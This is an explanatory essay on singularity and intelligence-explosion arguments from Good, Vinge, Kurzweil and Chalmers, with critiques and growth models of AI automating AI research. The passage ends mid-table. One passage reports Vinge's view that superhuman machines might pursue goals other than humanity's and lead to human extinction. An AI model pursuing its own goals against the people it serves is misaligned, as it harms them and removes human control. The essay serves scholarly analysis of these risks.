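# Forecasting and preparing for the technological singularity and transhumanist futures

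## What the singularity and transhumanism are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change so fast or so deep that people today cannot foresee its results. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to exceed current human limits of lifespan, mind and body. Unlike the singularity, which is a claim about what may happen, transhumanism is mostly a claim about what would be good, though its supporters also expect a fair amount of it to come true.

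The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that his colleague John von Neumann had said ever faster technological progress seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, used the word in a January 1983 column for *Omni* magazine, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first printed piece on the subject. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, gave the word the meaning that most later writers start from.

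In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when one divides by zero. A growth model has a mathematical singularity if some quantity in it goes to infinity at a finite date, which mainly means that the equation must stop describing the world before that date. The best-known writers on the technological singularity do not expect anything to become infinite. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, explained the name as an analogy for a place where the rules change. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has also said plainly that rates of change will stay finite.

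### Three claims under one name

By 2007 people were using the word "singularity" for several different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, sorted these uses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim. His essay appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI.

The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers now use "intelligence explosion" for any AI-driven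 acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The process behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones, however much of the work people still do. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three cases by what the AI systems might have to improve: software alone, software and chip designs, or both of these and the factories that make the chips. Better software takes effect soonest because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

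Vinge claimed that we cannot predict what follows the singularity, which he described as "a point where our models must be discarded". He argued for this by comparing humans with other animals. Most animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas humans can imagine the results of possible actions and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that did this at far higher speeds would be as far ahead of us as we are of other animals. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

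Yudkowsky makes the strong claim that nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own. His example is the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could predict only if you played at its level. The example supports less than he claims, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict with great confidence who will win. Vinge's 2005 wording was also milder. He described what follows the singularity as "less knowable" than what followed earlier inventions, which makes the horizon a matter of degree.

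The third meaning of the singularity is accelerating change, and its chief advocate is Kurzweil. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He argues that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so capability grows exponentially. The strong version of this view is that the growth curves are smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive.

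Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict, and Kurzweil's views illustrate this. Kurzweil accepts the strong form of acceleration, and his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps to a date of around 2045. He grants that people cannot comprehend the change at their present level of intelligence, but he expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt as it happens, so he rejects a lasting horizon. He had also predicted in 2005 that by the end of the century the non-biological part of our intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human mind. Vinge's strong claim rules out such predictions about a world run by minds far beyond ours. The prediction is also hard to reconcile with a strong intelligence explosion, because designers who think at the speed of transistors should push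 progress far above the old curve long before 2099.

Evidence for one claim may therefore be no evidence for another. Falling computer prices, for example, are relevant to acceleration but are little evidence of whether AI systems can improve AI. People still confuse these claims. In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that we are now in the singularity and added that it was all one exponential curve with no single tipping point. This is Kurzweil's kind of claim, not Good's. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events.

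Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* distinguishes two kinds of takeoff by how long the change would take. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might dispute when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. Vinge counted Kurzweil among those who expect a soft takeoff. The distinction may matter more for preparation than the choice of definition, since a hard takeoff leaves no time to prepare once it has started.

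### AGI and superintelligence

Two levels of machine ability come up throughout the literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Some writers require parity with a typical worker, others with the best professionals, and some include physical work. A forecast date for AGI therefore means little without the forecaster's definition. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

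Even "exceeds human performance" can mean different things. Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual person. Muehlhauser and Salamon use a much stricter standard, biological humanity as a whole, because a machine could outdo every individual scientist and still achieve less than all of them working together. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce one human insight.

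If he is right about the dog, speed alone will not take a machine to strong superhumanity. It could still take an AGI a long way, because an AGI, unlike a dog, can by definition do science. Engineers could run such a system faster than a person thinks, or run many copies side by side, so the step from AGI to weak superhumanity might be short. It is much harder to say whether anything would then take the system from weak to strong superhumanity, and this is the step that most needs support in the argument for an intelligence explosion.

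### Transhumanism from Huxley to the Declaration

The wish to escape ageing and death is as old as the epic of Gilgamesh, whose hero finds a plant that would save him and loses it to a snake. The name "transhumanism" is more recent, and the biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, popularized it in a 1957 essay. He wanted a word for the belief that humanity as a whole can transcend itself, with "man remaining man". He wrote there about living conditions and unused human possibilities, and hardly at all about machines.

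The modern meaning comes from Max More, a British-born philosopher who moved to California. In a 1990 essay he defined transhumanism as a class of philosophies that seek to guide people towards a posthuman condition. Like many humanists, More respected reason and science and rejected the idea of a supernatural afterlife. Unlike earlier humanists, he expected science and technology to alter human nature itself. In 1992 he co-founded the Extropy Institute, which ran conferences and a mailing list where people interested in life extension, AI and space met. The group had a strong libertarian leaning at first.

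The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, wanting it to be academically respectable and open to all political views. Its members agreed on a short Transhumanist Declaration that year and have since revised it. In the current version, they envision overcoming ageing, cognitive shortcomings and involuntary suffering. They also warn that new technologies could destroy most of what people value, call for research into reducing the risks, and favour leaving the choice of enhancements to individuals. Individual choice matters here because transhumanists have had to show why their programme differs from eugenics. American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people under eugenics laws between 1907 and 1963.

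Transhumanists hope to lengthen life, enhance human abilities and emulate brains on computers. Slowing or reversing ageing would let people live much longer. Some supporters speak of longevity escape velocity, a rate of medical progress at which remaining life expectancy rises by at least a year for each year lived. Kurzweil hopes people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever. Human enhancement means using drugs, genetic changes or implants to raise capacities above the healthy range, whereas ordinary medicine tries to restore lost function. Whole brain emulation would be a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Engineers would have to scan the brain finely, work out its network of neurons from the scan, and simulate the whole brain. Transhumanists disagree about whether the result would be conscious or would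 be the same person. Brain preservation means fixing or cooling a brain after legal death to preserve its structure, in the hope that later technology might revive or emulate it.

Transhumanism's main opponents, whom its supporters call bioconservatives, include the physician Leon Kass and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Kass fears that mastery over our own nature would take the meaning out of birth, ageing and work. Fukuyama fears that it would undermine the shared humanity on which equal rights rest. Both objections would be stronger if the technology worked.

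### How the two subjects connect

Superintelligence could give transhumanists what they want. If Good's machine were the last invention people needed to make, it could take over research on ageing and the brain, and might solve within a few years problems that now seem to need a century. Kurzweil's vision depends on people merging their minds with the machines and so sharing in the accelerating progress.

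Enhancing humans could also bring about the singularity. In his 1993 paper, Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent by itself, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely easier than building AI from nothing, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. Since then, AI has attracted far more money and made far more visible progress, so his guess now looks doubtful, though reaching superhuman intelligence by amplifying humans remains possible.

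Either future could also arrive without the other. Vinge's 2007 talk described worlds in which no singularity happens, and he still urged research on longer lives there because people who expect to be around in 500 years will take better care of the future. Nothing in the biology of ageing makes a superintelligence necessary for extending lives. Superhuman machines might also appear and do nothing for human bodies or minds, because the machines or the people who control them might have other goals. Vinge thought that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he listed human extinction among the possible results. Some transhumanists think a singularity is likely, while others expect no sudden change from AI.

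### Forecasts, scenarios and prophecies

Writing about these futures mixes forecasts, scenarios and prophecies, which need different treatment. A forecast states an outcome, a date and a probability, so anyone can score it later. If a forecaster gives many outcomes a 70 percent probability, about seven in ten should happen, so one miss does not refute the forecaster. A scenario describes one way events could go without claiming that they will. A prophecy claims that something will happen, but no event could count as evidence against it.

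Vinge's 1993 paper contains all three. He knew the complaint that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising success within thirty years, so he gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is nearly a forecast and lacks only a probability for "surprised". He also sketches a useful scenario in which engineers cannot manage the complexity of their own designs, hardware progress levels off in the early 2000s, and no superhuman intelligence ever emerges. It is useful because it gives the reader signs to look for. But he also writes that if the singularity can happen, it will, because competition between states and firms would defeat any ban. No evidence could refute this claim, since if the singularity never comes, one can always say that it was never possible.

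By 2005 Vinge had come to distrust what he called "a single grand projection". He advised an audience of computer specialists to work out several credible scenarios and watch for the symptoms of each. His four were a collapse of all computing, a levelling-off in which programmers live with old software forever, the singularity, and a state that enforces its laws everywhere through embedded chips. He admitted that a set like this does not cover every surprise. He did not mention that nobody can score a scenario for accuracy, or that a vivid one tends to seem likelier than it is.

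The subject has often looked like prophecy to outsiders. Yudkowsky complained about a fourth, empty meaning of "singularity", in which something huge but unspecified is about to happen and the people who expect it belong to a "geek religion". He said a real thesis should have premises and a conclusion, which a bare definition lacks. It is fair to apply this test to both believers and their critics.

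A strong horizon hides what comes after superhuman intelligence, but it does not rule out forecasting when such intelligence might arrive or preparing for it. Vinge said in 2007 that long-term thinking is impractical in a singularity future, almost by definition. In a 2008 interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he placed himself closer than most people to the view that nobody can see beyond the event. In the same answer, he said that human choices would matter to the outcome, especially if the transition took years.

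Each of these futures raises three questions: whether it is possible, how likely it is and when it might happen, and what, if anything, people should do beforehand. Many possible things never happen, so knowing that a future is possible does little to establish how likely it is. Even an unlikely future may be worth preparing for, because some preparations are cheap and others take decades.

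## The philosophical argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument takes up only a few sentences of his 1965 paper, and it is easier to test with the steps written out. As Good saw it:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass every human at designing machines, as at all other intellectual work.
2. If humans designed the first such machine, it could design a machine better than itself.
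3. That machine could do the same in turn, so machines would become ever more intelligent and leave humans far behind.

Good did not explain why the machine could improve on itself. The philosopher David Chalmers gave the reason in *The Singularity* (2010). The machine can design a better machine than any that humans can design, and humans designed it, so it can design a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. But this shows only that each machine can be better than the last. The improvements could keep shrinking so that the machines never pass a fixed ceiling. Humans end up far behind only if the improvements stay large enough to add up to a large gain.

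### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion must say which premise is false:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon after be AI more intelligent than any human, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon after be superintelligence, absent defeaters.
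4. So there will be superintelligence before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defines human-level intelligence as that of an average person, and superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100. These wide margins make his argument easier to defend than Vinge's dates, but less useful for planning the next decade.

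A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war and a decision to ban the research. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because his conclusion would then be trivially true.

Chalmers gives two arguments for expecting human-level AI. In the emulation argument, he starts from the premise that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts obey laws. He argues that people will be able to emulate this machine before long, and that an emulation that behaved like the brain would be human-level AI. How soon anyone could scan and simulate a brain is a question for neuroscience, and Chalmers allows centuries for it.

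Critics have objected to this argument on several grounds. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computer can emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be a conventional computer, so if the brain uses unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers might use them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside and judges intelligence by behaviour alone, because a machine that behaved superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The remaining objection is that something non-physical steers the brain and nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not rule it out.

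Chalmers's evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that our own existence is poor evidence that the process is easy, because even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a billion billion, anyone who asks the question must live on such a planet. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), a response to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers accepted that this worry has force. He noted that intelligence also evolved separately in octopuses, which is some evidence that it is not so rare, but he now relied mainly on the emulation argument.

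The premise that human-level AI will lead to more intelligent AI depends on how people build it. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. He says human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, though emulated researchers on fast computers might find a method that is. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit, but Chalmers's argument needs only a small extension, enough to pass the most intelligent human. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to suppose that the limit of what designers can achieve is exactly the limit of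 human ability.

### The proportionality thesis

The last premise, which takes us from slightly superhuman AI to superintelligence, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose a designer builds a system 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If the thesis is true, the new system is also a 10 per cent better designer, so it can build one that is 10 per cent better again. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail, with a gain of 10 per cent leading to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Starting both series at 100 shows how far apart they end up:

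| Generation | Every gain is 10 per cent | Every gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 20 | 673 | 121.4 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 121.4 |

With constant percentage gains, the steps grow from 10 points at the start to over 1,000 by the fiftieth generation. Intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at generation 49. With halving gains, the percentages never add up to more than 20, because each one covers half the remaining distance to 20. Compounding adds a little, so intelligence levels off about 21.4 per cent above its starting level.

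Diminishing returns do not always produce a ceiling. If each generation's gain were 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), intelligence would grow without limit, although it would take more than 600 generations to double. A critic therefore has to show that the gains shrink quickly, not just that they shrink.

Constant gains do not guarantee an explosion either. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, points out that a savings account at 1 per cent interest also grows exponentially but makes nobody suddenly rich. The length of each generation matters too. Forty-nine generations take almost a century if each lasts two years, but about four years if each lasts a month. Chalmers treats the shortening of generations as a separate "speed explosion", an idea he credits to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If designers running on computers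 doubled their own speed with each generation, the generations would last two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Halving the generation time therefore produces a mathematical singularity, unlike halving the gains, which puts a ceiling on intelligence. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinity, but he thinks the process could still go far beyond human ability before reaching a physical limit.

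To support the thesis, Chalmers suggests that a 10 per cent gain in relevant abilities would probably lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 per cent. He cites the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. His argument requires the thesis to hold only for a hundred or so generations of one suitable kind of system.

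McDermott's main objection was that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount, which excludes such a series. His reply is logically correct, but the objection then applies to the premise that a next generation of that kind will always exist. Chalmers acknowledged in 2012 that his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and wrote that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

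A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a parody of Good's argument. If we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher, that "superteacher" could train still better ones, since teaching teachers is part of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects such an explosion. Chalmers replies that we may have no way to train the first superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better, particularly as they approach the limits of the human brain. Both replies rely on facts about teaching, because the parody has the same form as Good's argument. A defender of the intelligence explosion therefore needs facts about AI design that make it different from teaching.

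### What could stop it

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three kinds. One kind, structural obstacles, would stop intelligence from amplifying itself. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, people might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish as in the halving series. He would be surprised if evolution had recently come close to a maximum. Designers might also get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse, but unlike evolution, they can identify a promising design that is quite different and switch straight to it.

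A correlation obstacle would arise if a capacity could amplify itself without much improving other capacities. For example, machines might become ever better programmers without getting better at science or at keeping the peace.

Manifestation obstacles, or defeaters, would keep people or machines from creating more intelligent machines even if they were able to. Some are circumstances, such as a disaster or an energy shortage. Others are motives: people might decide against building such machines, or the machines might see no advantage in creating successors. Chalmers thinks motives are most likely to prevent a singularity, though he doubts that a ban could last indefinitely. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not stop the research, since a foreign power might then develop the technology first.

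### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes up the question that Chalmers's commentators passed over. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a real quantity and that machines may approach the human level. But he rejects the hypothesis that self-improving machines will go through a sustained period of accelerating growth and become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is often too slow for this, since even a doubling every two years would take twenty years to multiply intelligence by a thousand. Most defenders have therefore assumed hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, this takes 18 months.

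Thorstad begins by arguing that an extraordinary claim starts with a low probability, so it needs very strong evidence to be credible. This objection is fair against the 18-month model but less fair against Chalmers, who claims only that superintelligence will arrive within centuries. Thorstad himself calculates that steady growth of 2 per cent a year would multiply intelligence by a thousand in about 350 years.

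Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked: the easy fish go first, and later ones take hours or days to catch. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the remaining problems would be just as hard. The best reply is that an intelligence explosion would also keep adding better researchers. Chip makers kept up the pace of improvement for decades, even as each researcher achieved less, by greatly increasing research effort. If AI does the research, each advance increases the research effort available. Whether that effort would grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty is a quantitative question, which can't be settled by the objection alone.

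Bottlenecks could also limit an intelligence explosion. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the remaining tenth, the whole process can never run more than ten times faster. Improving AI may involve mining, building factories and generating power, and Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of these thousands of times faster overnight. Yudkowsky accepts the principle. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he imagines researchers who think a thousand times faster but cannot run new physical experiments, and guesses that AI progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. Under Thorstad's formula, this guess implies that about 2 per cent of the work stays at its old speed. If 10 per cent did, progress would speed up by a factor of just under ten, which would still compress a decade of progress into about a year. The two men therefore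 disagree about how much of the work cannot be sped up, which neither has measured.

Thorstad adds that physical limits close off many routes to improvement. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing them more tightly creates heat that engineers struggle to remove. Nobody in the debate denies that limits exist, but their existence matters little without an estimate of how high they are. Chalmers answers that human brains are probably nowhere near them. Yudkowsky argues that a limit can still be extremely high, just as a supernova's heat is finite but far beyond what any protective suit could withstand.

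Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. This is good evidence against any forecast that infers intelligence from computing power alone. It is weaker as a measurement of intelligence, because the result depends on the scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and we can't tell from the game which of the two measures intelligence.

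Thorstad is more convincing when he criticizes the evidence for the proportionality thesis. The Turing example comes from a single moment at the start of computing, before the easy discoveries had been used up, so it doesn't show whether gains will continue over many generations. It also relies on equating intelligence with design ability, though some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Turing's advantage as a designer may not have been small, either. Bostrom supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement was getting easier. But the doublings that Thorstad examines were in hardware, and they took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. Both criticisms seem right to me, but they only remove the support for the thesis and don't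 show that it is false.

### Chollet and the role of the environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, made a different objection in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that a mind works only as part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A newborn human brain placed in an octopus might not survive a few days. Children who grow up outside human society do not learn to speak. On this view, improving the brain alone is like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky's guess about fast researchers comes from his reply to this essay.

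Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Laplace's rule for predicting coin tosses. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) of landing heads. After four heads and no tails, for example, the chance of tails is one in six. The rule does no better than chance on a fair coin, but its estimate approaches the true bias of any biased coin. A person does better still by also noticing patterns, such as heads and tails alternating. Neither would beat chance across all possible universes, but the theorem fails as an objection because our universe is full of regularities, and some methods exploit more of them than others do.

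The argument from culture is harder to answer. Yudkowsky's main example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any human, without the knowledge players had built up over centuries. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate as much experience as it needs by playing itself. A researcher trying to build a better AI system has to run experiments, and some of these are slow and expensive. Yudkowsky grants that any learner needs some experience, and he is right that Chollet has not shown it needs a lot, but AlphaGo Zero does not show that a little is enough.

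Chalmers answered similar doubts in 2012 by saying that if intelligence requires a body and a culture, engineers can give AI both. They could put it in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts. A machine with internet access would inherit much of humanity's techne without having to rediscover it.

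Chollet's best point is that no single person could build advanced AI, so a machine could surpass every individual, which was Good's standard, without surpassing the civilization that built it. Yudkowsky replies that large groups work together inefficiently, as when the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. Chalmers's reply, that speed and numbers could close the gap, is stronger. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Both replies work only if designing AI is the kind of problem that fast thinking can solve, which Chollet doubts. He argues that science has progressed at a roughly linear rate despite new tools. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this for recent history but blames human institutions, which he would not expect to hold back a single machine.

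### Is intelligence one quantity?

The percentages above assume that intelligence can be measured on a scale. Many psychologists believe in a general factor, *g*, that correlates with many different mental abilities in people. Others think it is a statistical artefact, and even if it is real in people, the same abilities may not correlate in machines. The argument also depends on which scale is used. On a logarithmic scale, the series in which intelligence grows by 10 per cent each time becomes a series of equal steps, so the percentage gains shrink and the proportionality thesis fails. Chalmers acknowledges this and requires a measure that fits our ordinary judgements well enough for the conclusion to be meaningful.

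His main answer is to restate the argument without intelligence. Suppose that systems with more of some capacity G, such as programming skill, can create systems with proportionately more of it. Suppose also that people can create systems with more G than they have, and that enough G always brings more of some other capacity H that we care about, such as scientific reasoning. Then both G and H will explode unless something prevents it. This argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. Even if G does not bring H directly, it may bring the ability to build other systems that have H. For example, good designers need not be happy, but they might become better at creating happy beings.

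The commentators who doubted the concept of intelligence did not overturn this version. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure devised by humans will be biased towards humans. Chalmers replied that it will at least measure something humans care about. Selmer Bringsjord equated levels of intelligence with classes of computing machine and argued that a machine of one class can never create one of a higher class. Chalmers pointed out that mice, apes and Einstein might all belong to the same class, which would leave plenty of room within it for intelligence greater than ours. Chollet himself defined intelligence in 2019 as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and Thorstad suggests this definition as one way to make the singularity hypothesis precise.

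The restated argument, however, needs separate evidence for each link between G and H. The word "intelligence" made it seem natural that a better programmer would also be a better scientist or strategist. An explosion in programming ability alone would transform the software industry, but it would not necessarily produce Good's machine.

### What argument can settle

Argument alone nearly establishes that human-level AI is possible, because human brains exist and there is little reason to think they work by anything other than physical processes. We cannot use the same argument to predict when such AI will arrive. We need little more evidence to conclude that human-level AI could be made slightly better, provided that people reach the human level by machine learning or another method they can improve. Some objections can also be rejected on logical grounds alone, including the appeal to the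 "no free lunch" theorem and the claim that any limit at all rules out an explosion.

The proportionality thesis is an empirical claim, so neither a definition from Chalmers nor Thorstad's observation that most growth slows down can settle it. It depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, and on how much of the work stays slow when thinking speeds up. Evidence is also needed on whether skill at AI design brings other abilities with it. Whether defeaters prevent an intelligence explosion depends largely on decisions that people have yet to make.

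Earlier machines provide limited evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. Good predicted one only after machines surpassed human designers, so for most of the sixty years since he wrote, both his supporters and his critics expected to see no sustained self-improvement. Mohamed El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, nevertheless counted its absence against the hypothesis. The evidence has begun to change as AI systems take on more of the work of building AI. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asked a publicly available AI system to train a language model from scratch. It did so after a single prompt, but the new model was far weaker than the system that built it. A direct test of the proportionality thesis would have to give AI systems of different ability the same computing power and measure how much better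 a successor each could build.

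## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Chalmers's argument does not specify how much each generation of machines improves on the last, or how long a generation takes. Mathematical models quantify both. They cannot show that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they can show which measurements matter and how a small change in one of them can turn an explosion into a slowdown.

### Solomonoff's example

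Ray Solomonoff published one of the earliest such models, the "speed explosion" that Chalmers discusses, in 1985. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, presents it as a toy case. AI researchers take over the work of speeding up computers, and each doubling of speed halves the time they need for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, the total in years is:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

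After t years, the computers run 4/(4 − t) times as fast as they did at the start. They are 4 times as fast after three years and about 100 times as fast two weeks before the end of the fourth. The formula has a mathematical singularity at exactly four years.

Like Chalmers, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter doubted in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that physics would allow the infinity. The example would break down well before it reached physical limits, because it assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, that a doubling requires only thought, and that the new computers are ready at once. None of these assumptions holds for real chip making, and later models replace them with quantities that researchers could try to measure.

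### The feedback equation

Most recent models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use this version:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power, and dA/dt is how fast that quality rises.
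- E is the amount of research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- λ (lambda) is the return on extra labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they add less than that, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed staff sees its percentage rate of progress halve each time software quality doubles.

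So far the equation could describe any kind of research. AI research becomes different once AI systems do all of it, because better software then enlarges the workforce. If engineers halve the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same computers can run twice as many. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

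Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is k^λ × A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, this rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the software keeps improving but at an ever lower percentage rate. Researchers usually state the condition as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady percentage rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1. More intuitively, r is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. If twice the effort makes the software four times as good, r is 2.

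The step E = kA is exact only if A measures how efficiently AI systems run. If progress comes as more capable systems, the modeller has to assume that doubling a system's capability is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this treats numbers and talent as interchangeable, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem but note that it may make their estimate of r too low. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, then making AI researchers more talented adds more than the equation accounts for. Ord concludes that this kind of model describes an explosion of labour, and that the explosion of intelligence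 still has to be modelled.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three fields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software alone takes to double the efficiency of training. The growth rate then reaches ten times its starting level after eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months. At that speed, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

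Doublings slow down if β is larger than λ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, the difference is −0.3, r is 0.7, and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. The table gives the total months elapsed after each doubling, with the steady case (r = 1) between the accelerating and slowing cases.

| Doublings | Software quality | λ − β = 0.39 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
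| 3 | 8 times | 10.6 | 13.5 | 16.9 |
| 5 | 32 times | 14.1 | 22.5 | 35.6 |
| 7 | 128 times | 16.1 | 31.5 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 512 times | 17.3 | 40.5 | 107.0 |

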